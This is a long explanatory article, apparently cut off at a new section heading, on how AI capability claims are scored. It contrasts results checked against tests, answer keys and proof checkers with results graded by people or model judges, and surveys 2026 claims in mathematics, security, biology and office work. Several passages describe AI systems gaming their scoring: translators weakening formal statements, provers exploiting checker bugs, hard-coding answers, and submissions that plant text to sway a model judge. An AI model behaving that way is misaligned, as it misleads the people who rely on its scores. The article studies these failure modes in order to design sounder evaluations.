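# Which AI capability claims can be checked against an external reference and which rest on graders

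## How an AI result is scored and what counts as an external reference

An AI capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, such as prove theorems, repair software, or answer medical questions as well as a doctor. Developers, governments and independent testers support such claims with evaluations, in which they give the system tasks and score its output. Some scores depend on something other than the scorer's opinion, such as whether a proof checker accepts a proof or whether a protein binds to its target in the laboratory. For much other work, such as a market report or a legal memo, a person or another AI model has to read the output and decide whether it is good.

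Auditors, regulators and insurers act on scores without having watched the system work, so they care whether a score was checked against an external reference or depends on a grader's opinion. A score based on opinion gives them less to re-examine in a dispute. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the grading method is part of their evidence. However, laws such as the European Union's AI Act require evaluation while leaving its technical content largely open.

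### The parts of a result

An example in Inspect's *Standard Scorers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, contains most of the parts of a result. The task is to answer the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model's reply is the output. The dataset stores the answer "Paris", so it serves as an answer key with one entry. The scoring rule is a short program that checks whether the reply ends with that word. With a few hundred such questions, the software can compute an aggregate score, usually the percentage of correct replies. Someone then uses that score to support a claim, perhaps that the model knows geography.

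The scoring rule matters as much as the answer key. If the key is "Paris" and the rule accepts only replies that end with the target, a model that replies "Paris, on the Seine" gives the right answer but scores zero. This is a false fail, an output that should have passed but was scored as a failure. A model that replies "anywhere but Paris" gets full marks, which is a false pass. Inspect's *Scorers* also lists a looser rule that accepts the target anywhere in the reply, which would pass both answers.

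A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on the same work. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that some people use "benchmark" for a single test and "evaluation" for the whole activity, but the guide itself calls a single test an evaluation. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices in the field "are only beginning to emerge".

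Many current benchmarks test agents. An agent is a system that pursues a goal on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter in a loop and choosing each step based on the result of the last. A model becomes an agent through surrounding software that passes its instructions to the tools and returns the results. An agent's score therefore reflects the model and this software together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly, and either can contribute to a better score.

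A final score doesn't show the choices made in aggregating the results. Suppose an AI model acts as the judge of another model's 100 answers. It marks 60 correct and 30 incorrect, and returns unreadable verdicts on the other ten. The rules in Inspect's *Model Grading* exclude those ten from the average, so accuracy is 60 out of 90, or 67%. An evaluator who counted them as failures would report 60%. However, if the model being tested ignores the requested answer format, its reply stays in the denominator as a wrong answer under Inspect's *Scoring Policy*.

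When an agent attempts a task several times, its score also depends on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, about 42%, and the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The 98% figure fits a claim that the agent can find a solution when someone is there to pick it out. The 42% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to put the agent in front of customers.

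Going from a score to a claim about capability is the riskiest step, because no scoring rule covers it. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats a benchmark as a sample. The 200 problems in a coding test represent all the problems its makers might have set, and a different 200 would rank the models slightly differently. A claim about "coding ability" covers far more than those 200 problems, and it also assumes that they resemble the work people want done.

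### Three conditions for an external reference

An external reference is something that a person or program compares an output with, and it is fixed independently of the grader's opinion of that output. It has to be independent, uniform and repeatable.

A reference is independent if the grader's opinion of the output does not affect it. It can be established after the output is produced. For example, researchers learn whether a newly designed protein binds to its target only from a later experiment, but the binding does not depend on what anyone thinks of the design.

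Uniformity means that everyone who applies the reference to the same output gets the same verdict. A standard such as "the report is well organised" may be written years before a model produces its report, yet two careful readers may still apply it differently. Anthropic advises developers that on a good task two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to do, similarly lists "everyone agrees what good solutions are" among the properties of a verifiable task. Agreement does not by itself create an external reference, however. Two experts may agree because they compared the output with the same fixed thing, or because they trained in the same place and share a taste. Their agreement is useful evidence in both cases, but only the comparison with something fixed satisfies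 independence.

A reference is repeatable if an outsider can apply it again. A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping one or both private. Scoring against a private key can still be uniform, but outsiders can't repeat it and must trust the results unless the owner lets an auditor run the comparison.

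A result is checked if its verdict comes from an external reference through a procedure that others can repeat. It is graded if its verdict depends on a person or a model judging the output. A checked result can still be wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is how well the measurement supports the claim someone makes from it. An external reference does much more to secure reliability than validity.

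### The range of scoring rules

Scoring rules range from those that leave a grader nothing to decide to those that leave the grader everything.

| Scoring rule | Independent of the grader's view? | Same verdict for everyone? | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine check | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the formal statement or the tests |
| Measured event | Yes | Yes, once the threshold is settled | If the experiment can run again or the record is open |
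| Answer key matched by software | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the key |
| Answer key applied by a model | The key is; the matching is not | Mostly, though borderline answers vary | Approximately |
| Rubric | The criteria are; the verdicts are not | More often when the criteria are narrow | The procedure, but not always the verdict |
| Overall judgment or preference | No | No | Only by collecting new opinions |

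In a machine check, a program tests the output against a formal condition and needs no stored solution. Wei's example is sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Machine checks include unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of software and compare its behaviour with what the test's author expects. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, a repair succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

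A measured event is a change in the world that an instrument or a record registers. Anthropic describes an agent that finishes by reporting that it has booked a flight. That message is part of the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, which a program can check. A laboratory assay can similarly check a protein design, but it costs much more.

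Once someone has solved a problem and recorded the solution in an answer key, checking any proposed answer is trivial, as Wei observes. Software can do the comparison when answers are short. For example, Inspect has a rule that compares mathematical expressions for equivalence, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

This kind of matching doesn't work for longer replies, so evaluators often give the answer key to a model judge. In Inspect, the judge receives the question, the reply and a criterion, such as that the answer should name Paris. It generates reasoning followed by a grade, which the software extracts. The judge normally runs at the provider's default settings, which often include some randomness, so grades for borderline answers can change between runs. Reducing the randomness makes these changes less frequent but doesn't always eliminate them. If the evaluator doesn't specify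 a grader, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader applies to an output. Some rubrics describe a series of levels and what a response must contain to reach each one. Others break quality into separate criteria, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) classifies each criterion as a hard rule or a principle. The form of the rubric affects how much discretion the grader has. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes-or-no criteria on the grounds that annotators can label them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and "substantially more subjective calibration". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses software to check any criterion for which the relevant content can be extracted and compared with a known target, and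 uses a model judge for the rest.

In the methods furthest from an external reference, a grader gives an overall mark or picks the better of two outputs. Public "arenas" rank models using many such choices by ordinary users. El Filali and Bedar warn that these preferences may favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* mentions in passing that a choice between two outputs assigns no value to a single response. A model can therefore win most of its comparisons even when both answers are poor.

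One score often combines several rules. Anthropic sketches an evaluation of an agent handling a customer refund. A program confirms that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed, and the conversation took no more than ten turns, while a model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy. If every part must pass, a run that meets all the other conditions can still fail on the judge's opinion, so the combined result is graded. The mixture can be harder to notice in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier benchmark, HorizonMath, that accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision. A model could cheat by writing the number into the formula, so the benchmark adds a model judge to reject such answers. A reader who knew only about the numerical match would think the whole result was checked against the reference.

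The definitions above draw the line between answer keys that software matches and answer keys that a model applies. Results just on either side of that line may differ little in practice. Judging whether a paragraph names Paris is far easier than judging whether a research report is thorough, although both produce graded results.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematical proof looks like the safest case, though a machine can check only part of the claim. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks that each proof follows the rules of the logic. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates two questions that still organise the subject. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the proof is a correct derivation in the formal system, which a machine can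 check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what its author claims. Pollack argued that no machine can settle the second question, because what the author means is informal.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem from its statement in ordinary language to a benchmark score. A person or a model translates the problem into Lean, a prover writes a proof, Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it, and other software totals the acceptances. The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The original problem may be false, the translation may have changed it, and the scoring software may have a loophole.

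*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example with a standard theorem of analysis, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) A faithful formal version takes a set K that is compact and not empty, and states

∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x),

that is, some single point x of K has a value at least as large as every other. If the translator forgets the words "not empty", the statement becomes false, since an empty set has no point at which to attain anything. If the translator swaps the order of the two quantifiers, it becomes

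∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Now each y can have its own x, so choosing x = y proves the claim at once. The kernel would certify that proof with the same certainty as a proof of the real theorem.

Lean's conventions can change a statement's meaning even without any such slip. Every arithmetic operation in Lean has to return a value, so 2/0 equals 0, and among the natural numbers 2 − 3 also equals 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found benchmark statements in which natural-number subtraction had changed the problem. They also describe a statement whose assumptions contradicted each other, which a prover could prove in one line because anything follows from a contradiction.

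Ordinary mathematical language can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent attempted a problem of Paul Erdős that uses the word "density", which has several precise meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. The proofs are correct, but whether the agent solved the problem depends on which reading Erdős intended, and someone who knows the field has to judge that.

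The danger grows when an AI system does the translating, because it can make its own task easier. The system prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids the model from weakening a hypothesis or choosing definitions that make the goal trivially true. It also states that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

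Even the narrower question of whether a valid proof exists takes some care to answer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. The editor shows tick marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted. A command lists the axioms the proof relies on, which exposes placeholders and assumptions the proof's author added. Another tool replays the stored proof through the kernel. For a proof that might be an attempt to deceive, a program called Comparator builds it in a sealed environment, replays it, and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a separate trusted file. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. Even then, users have to trust the logic, the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox, and the human who wrote the trusted statement.

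Such precautions respond to past failures. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one proof command report success even though nothing had passed ordinary kernel verification. The bug appeared in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover.

A proof checker is thus an external reference for the claim that a particular formal statement has a proof. For the claim that an AI system solved a known problem, somebody must also read the statement to confirm that it expresses that problem. This takes much less work than refereeing the proof because, as Pollack noted, the reader needs to check only the assumptions, the statement and the definitions that the statement uses. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that asks models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, shows how to organise this reading. Of its formal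 statements, 50 came from a public library and 18 were generated with software. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each generated statement. All the statements are public, so any mathematician can dispute one.

### Tests, merges and payments

Unit tests and answer keys raise the same issue, because people write them. For its *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR selected 18 issues from two large open-source projects, keeping only those for which the author of the original human fix had also written unit tests. Such tests meet all three conditions: they do not depend on a grader's view of the AI's code, they give everyone the same verdict, and anyone can run them. But they check only what one programmer thought worth testing. They can therefore establish that the code passes the author's tests, but the claim that it is a good fix goes further,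 because the tests may not cover readability or fit with the rest of the project. Tests and answer keys can also contain errors.

A code merge is harder to classify. When a maintainer merges an AI-written change into a project, the project's history records it, so any outsider can confirm that it happened. But it happened because the maintainer, who has to live with the code, judged it acceptable, and a different maintainer might have refused. The classification should therefore depend on what is claimed about the merge. "Maintainers merged 40 of 100 changes" is a checked result, while "40 of the 100 changes were good" is a graded result with the maintainers as graders. If a panel or a model estimates whether a maintainer *would* merge a change, the result is graded under either wording, because no merge has taken place.

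A client's payment for a finished job directly measures revenue, but as evidence of quality it is also just one person's opinion. Paying costs the client money, so it is a more serious judgment than a tick on a form. It still reflects that client's standards, and perhaps a deadline or a contract that made refusal awkward. An auditor can verify the payment but cannot apply the client's same judgment to another piece of work.

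### Does every reference rest on judgment?

One could object that even in these cases the distinction between checked and graded results is an illusion, because every reference rests on someone's judgment. People chose Lean's axioms, wrote the formal statement, and decided which behaviours the tests would cover and how strongly a protein must bind to count as binding. On this view, a checked result is a graded result for which the judgment was made in advance.

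De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised an older form of this objection about mathematical proofs in 1979. They argued that proofs gain credibility as colleagues read, question and reuse them, and that a machine-checked proof allows only blind faith or disbelief. Pollack accepted their premise, and held that all belief comes from somebody's experience of understanding, but he rejected their conclusion because a community can examine a checker as it examines a proof. A simple checker is a short program that is far easier to understand than almost any substantial formal proof, and sceptics can run the same proof through another checker written by other people.

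The same answer applies to AI results generally. Every score involves judgment, but it matters when people made that judgment, whether others can inspect it, and whether the output can influence it.

A judgment made before the output exists cannot be adjusted to fit it, and it can be reused. Adamczewski and Bloom compare their benchmark with First Proof, which uses unpublished research problems and asks for proofs in ordinary language. In First Proof's second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. The referees could weigh novelty and exposition and ask for revisions, which a proof checker cannot do. But their judgments were subjective, and the organisers must arrange new reviews for every new system, whereas a formal statement has to be reviewed only once.

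Inspection matters because anyone who finds a mistake in a test file, an answer key or a formal statement can fix it and rescore every past output. A grader's impression is harder to revisit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the model judge's logs along with those of the model under test. An outsider can then see what the judge wrote, though a second run may still produce a different grade.

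Model judges are most vulnerable to being influenced by the model under test, because they read what it writes. A submission might contain a sentence saying that it passes, or a forged marker that seems to end the submission and begin new instructions. Inspect's default templates add a fresh random code to the markers around each field, so a marker forged earlier cannot include it, and they instruct the judge to treat the submission as data. Inspect also uses only the last grade in the judge's reply, in case the judge quotes an earlier one. Because the random codes make every grading request slightly different, rescoring the same outputs may not reproduce the original grades exactly. Human graders can also be influenced by a submission's length and confidence.

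Machine checks can also be exploited, but to a lesser degree than judges. The faulty Lean command gave an output a verdict it should not have received, and training provers to maximise accepted proofs rewards them for finding such flaws. But engineers can fix flaws of this kind permanently. In FrontierMath Erdős, only the text of the proof leaves the model's environment, and Comparator checks it in a separate environment that the model cannot reach. Engineers cannot isolate a judge from the text it has to read.

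The reply doesn't address one part of the objection, which is that people also decide what to measure and tend to choose what they can score. The network's guide warns that automated scoring pulls evaluators towards abilities that machines can readily score, at the expense of the abilities evaluators care about. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade had agreed answers that were fast to verify. Plenty of valuable work has no such answers. Anthropic's engineers note that "comprehensive" means something different for a market scan, a review of a company before its purchase and a scientific report, and that experts may disagree about whether a given report is comprehensive. An evaluator who insisted on an external reference for such work would end up scoring something else, such as whether the citations resolve or the figures match a filing.

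## Which current capability claims are checked and which are graded

Most of the best-known AI results of 2026 in mathematics, security and biology are checked, while most claims about office work and medicine are graded. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a borderline case because its answers are private. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the top score on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The scores below for Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index are for the model Claude Fable 5.2 and come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

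| Claim | Scoring rule | Who or what gives the verdict | What an outsider could repeat | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote a full formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Every step must follow from Lean's axioms | Lean and two other checking programs | The whole check, from public files | Checked |
| OpenAI's models proved famous open conjectures | The same | Lean, with mathematicians reading the statement | The check and the reading | Checked |
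| GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | The final answer must match a stored one | Software run by Epoch AI | Little, because most problems are private | Checked, but only by Epoch |
| GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | An attack on a known flaw must work | The software under attack | The attack, given its code | Checked |
| Audits with AI found two critical flaws in PHP | An attack must succeed on an unpatched server | The server | The attack, on an old version | Checked |
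| About 11% of proteins designed with GPT-6.2 bound their targets | The binding signal must pass a threshold | A laboratory instrument | The experiment, given the sequences | Checked |
| GPT-6 Astra deciphered historical messages | A key must turn the cipher into sensible text | Anyone who applies the key | The decoding | Checked if the key leaves little to guess |
| Models repair real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Unit tests must pass | Test software | The test run | Checked |
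| 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | The reply must match an answer key | A model judge | The comparison, approximately | Graded |
| GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer | Wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not correct | A model judge with an answer key | The comparison, on a public sample | Graded |
| 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | Would a maintainer merge the change? | An estimate of the maintainer's decision | The procedure, but no real merge | Graded |
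| Models answer health questions well (HealthBench) | Criteria written by physicians | A model judge | The grading, approximately | Graded |
| Models match professionals on office tasks (GDPval) | Preference between two pieces of work | Professionals who don't know which is the AI's | Only new opinions | Graded |
| 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Is the work at least as good as a professional's? | Human evaluators | Only new opinions | Graded |

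### Proofs and exact answers

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is among the easiest AI results to re-examine. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the new claim is only that a complete version passes a machine check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents proved 29,511 theorems over eleven days in August 2026, and people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that this line matches the theorem's statement in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. The proof is about 13 million lines long, too long for a referee to read, but a sceptic can see what it proves by reading the one-line statement.

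The verdict still depends on the checking software. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem, and Lean displayed the proof as correct. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0-rc1 fixes it. This is a good reason to use several checkers, as Anthropic did.

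Unlike Anthropic's proofs, OpenAI's proofs of autumn 2026 settle open questions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. OpenAI released that proof with a Lean version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the company's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October and put the proof into Lean the next day. A new theorem may have no standard formal statement to compare the Lean version with, so specialists have more to read before they can confirm that Lean checked the intended statement.

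FrontierMath checks answers just as mechanically, but Epoch keeps most of the problems private, so outsiders have to trust its account of the run. The benchmark also doesn't require proofs, so a model can sometimes get the right number by spotting a pattern in small cases, without being able to show why it holds.

### Attacks, proteins and ciphers

Running an attack shows whether it works. If the attacker's code makes a program do something it should refuse to do, the flaw exists. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor in security work, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards, so the score reflects what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from it.

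Researchers found the flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, during ordinary security work. PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws, which researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The break-ins confirm that there was a real flaw, but they don't show how much the models contributed to the discovery or how many false alarms the researchers had to discard.

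The protein designs were checked by laboratory tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding across five targets. According to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, 35 of 322 tested designs bound, or 10.9%. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. The 10.9% is therefore the rate for the whole pipeline after filtering, and GPT-6.2's rate on its own could be quite different. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but that was a separate study, so the comparison is only rough.

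Binding rates were much higher in a second experiment, which had the easier task of redesigning parts of antibodies that already worked. Of the new sequences for nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, 128 of 182 (70%) bound their targets, as did 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments (66%). The claim "AI-designed proteins bind their targets" could therefore describe a success rate of 11% or 70%. OpenAI also reported that 43.7% of an unreleased model's designs met the requirements of the MotifBench benchmark, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. That comparison was done by computer, and laboratory tests have yet to confirm it.

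People still choose the threshold for binding, so it helps if they don't know whose design they are judging. Adaptyv, a laboratory, tested proteins designed by several Claude models and was not told which model had designed each one. It measured binding strength with surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that detects molecules sticking to a surface.

A deciphered message can largely be checked by reading it. Germany's ADFGVX cipher of the First World War arranges letters and digits in a six-by-six grid and replaces each with the labels of its row and column. In an example from *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026), a grid built from the keyword HOUSE turns PRINZ into FX GD DX FV VD. A different keyword gives a different grid, and deciphering with the wrong one produces gibberish.

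A wrong key can produce sensible text by luck if the message is short enough, as the mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1949. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English has roughly 3.2 bits of predictable structure per letter, which gibberish lacks, so after about 28 letters (88 ÷ 3.2) only one key should still give readable English. The same reasoning applies to more complicated ciphers, which need longer messages.

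The German radio message can also be checked against a source outside the text. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) relays prinz's account that the model matched the contents to naval records from 1918, which a historian can look up. Codes that use a number for a whole name require more judgment, because a number that appears only once could fit several people. Any newly read letter could have this problem, including the one from 1809 in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), which Carter Church read in six hours with GPT-6 Astra after it had gone unsolved for two centuries.

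### Guessing on unknown facts

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The underlying test, AA-Omniscience, consists of short factual questions with stored answers. A model judge compares each reply with the stored answer and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of replies not marked correct. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gives wrong answers to 236 and declines the other 164. Its rate is 236 out of 400, or 59%, although it was wrong on fewer than a quarter of all questions.

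These are graded results, though most of the judge's decisions are easy. Replies that hedge are harder to grade. If a model writes that it isn't sure but the year was probably 1912, and the correct year is 1913, the judge has to decide whether that was a guess or a refusal to answer. Such cases might explain a gap of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 59% and 4%.

### Missing attempts and selected tasks

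A checked success shows that a system did something once. To calculate a success rate, a reader also needs the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the tasks.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain kind of theorem on each attempt. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The developer can then publish a proof that passes every check, and readers can't tell from the proof whether it took one attempt or 300.

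Anthropic acknowledges that "a number of" Claude's initial attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, but doesn't say how many. The agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the statements still to prove. The failures don't weaken the proof, but they matter for estimating what the next project of this size would cost and how likely it is to finish.

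The number of attempts matters less when people can reuse the best result. Scientific American describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. After two months and more than 36,000 tests of different reaction mixtures, the system had cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier Stanford benchmark. Most of those mixtures didn't need to work, because the laboratory can keep using the cheapest one.

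Even on easy questions, a company could truthfully advertise different scores for the same model, depending on whether the model has to answer correctly once or every time. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, consists of easy questions that testers put to a model many times. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer was enough. When every answer had to be correct, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

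The choice of tasks can distort a rate just as much. A list of the theorems that AI proved in a year leaves out the problems the same models failed to solve, and developers naturally announce the successes. The remedy is to choose the problems before anyone tries them, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with their 68 open conjectures. prinz's cipher came from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ones, which helps a little, but solvers could start with whichever looked easiest.

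A list fixed in advance can also favour a model if the tasks on it are unusually easy. Anthropic took the 16 targets for its protein tests from Adaptyv's earlier public competitions, hackathons and benchmark. This allows comparison with previous entries, but success on these targets doesn't show how often the model would succeed on proteins that nobody has worked on.

### When a model fails

A failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than a checked success is that it can. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that chance would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% at the same level of confidence would take about 300 consecutive failures. These figures apply only to repeated attempts under the same conditions.

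A model that fails at a task under some conditions can succeed under others. Anthropic's agents on the Fermat project needed better software around them. Claude expressed doubt about a new result it had found connected with the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. Anthropic writes that the model reached the final result "after some encouraging prompts". A tester who had stopped at the first sign of doubt would have recorded a failure.

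Models can also decline to answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran biology tests on an unreleased model and compared it with existing ones. Two of the existing models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some tests but scored higher than the new model on those they did answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates the ability of a capable model that refuses often. Leaving them out can also mislead, because the questions a model answers may not be typical of the rest. A low score due largely to refusals gives a regulator little assurance that a model couldn't help someone make a weapon, because users sometimes find ways around refusals.

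### Controlled studies of AI help

Human uplift studies measure how much AI helps people, whereas the results so far concern what AI systems do, mostly on their own. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without an AI system and compare the two groups. Unlike a benchmark, a study with a control group provides an estimate of what the same kind of people would have achieved without the AI.

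Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, 15 of them randomised. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Biology was the most common subject, and seven studies looked at whether AI could help someone do serious harm. Three were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. The published studies may therefore not be typical, which is the same problem that missing attempts cause.

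Random assignment addresses whether the AI caused the difference between groups, but it doesn't determine how researchers score the outcome, which varies across studies. A biology study, for instance, could record whether a participant's laboratory procedure worked, which is a measured event, or ask experts to score a written plan, which makes the result graded.

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. This result is partly checked and partly graded. Time can be measured, but the developers reported their own times, with screen recordings as a record, and a task was finished only when someone judged the code good enough. The tools are also far behind those of late 2026, so the result is more useful as an example of method than as a guide to current AI.

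Graders in these studies may guess which group a participant belonged to and mark accordingly, a risk that measured outcomes avoid. Researchers can hide the group from graders, but text written with AI often reads differently from text written without it.

Paskov and colleagues found other difficulties that a measured outcome does not solve. A developer may update the AI system in the middle of a study, so participants do not all receive the same treatment. Members of the control group may use AI anyway, which makes the measured benefit too small. People also become better at using AI over time, so a result from one year's novices may not hold for the next year's. For now, a well-run uplift study with a measured outcome provides good evidence about a particular system and a particular group of users, but that evidence quickly goes out of date.

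### Software checks in business

Companies that deploy agents have begun to score them with conventional software rather than opinion. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* links the change to businesses giving agents longer and more important tasks. A program can cheaply check whether the totals in an agent's spreadsheet match, and it gives the same result every time. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a less consistent alternative, the model judge that Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, uses in production. The judge scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

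The same researchers then found a serious weakness in their software checks. They had used AI coding models to write 603 checks, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, they took a finished document and changed its most important number, the one a client would care about most. The checks' verdicts were perfectly consistent, but none of the 38 checks failed the altered document. In 25 cases the document kept a perfect score. In the other 13, the check detected the error but averaged it with so many other items that the score fell by at most 10.7%.

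Scale's remedy is to test each check on a deliberately damaged document before using it, and to fail the whole task if a key fact is wrong. It still uses a model judge for the parts of a rubric that software can't assess. Scale sells this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in the approach, but any buyer could repeat the experiment with damaged documents at little expense.

Some companies are moving from fixed checks towards model judges. ZenML's *Building Verifiers and Evaluation Infrastructure for Long-Horizon AI Agent Tasks* describes one of them, Theta, which says fixed checks become impractical for many long tasks in software and finance. Each method may suit different work. A fixed check can verify the total on an invoice, but it may miss what makes an investment memo sound if nobody listed it beforehand.

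Industry vocabulary obscures the difference between checked and graded claims. *Agent Eval Systems* (Lei, 2026), a framework from the AI training company Mercor, defines a verifier as "an isolated program or agent" that inspects a run and returns a score between 0 and 1. Under that definition, a vendor can describe an agent's work as verified when only another model has inspected it.

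## How a passed test or a matched answer can still mislead

A result checked by software can still mislead, for two reasons. The test or answer key may be wrong, so that good work fails or bad work passes. Or people may claim more than a sound test supports. For example, a code fix may pass every test even though the project's maintainers would reject it.

Most of the evidence on both problems comes from coding benchmarks, where auditors have examined the tests and maintainers have reviewed code that passed them.

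### Tests that reject correct repairs

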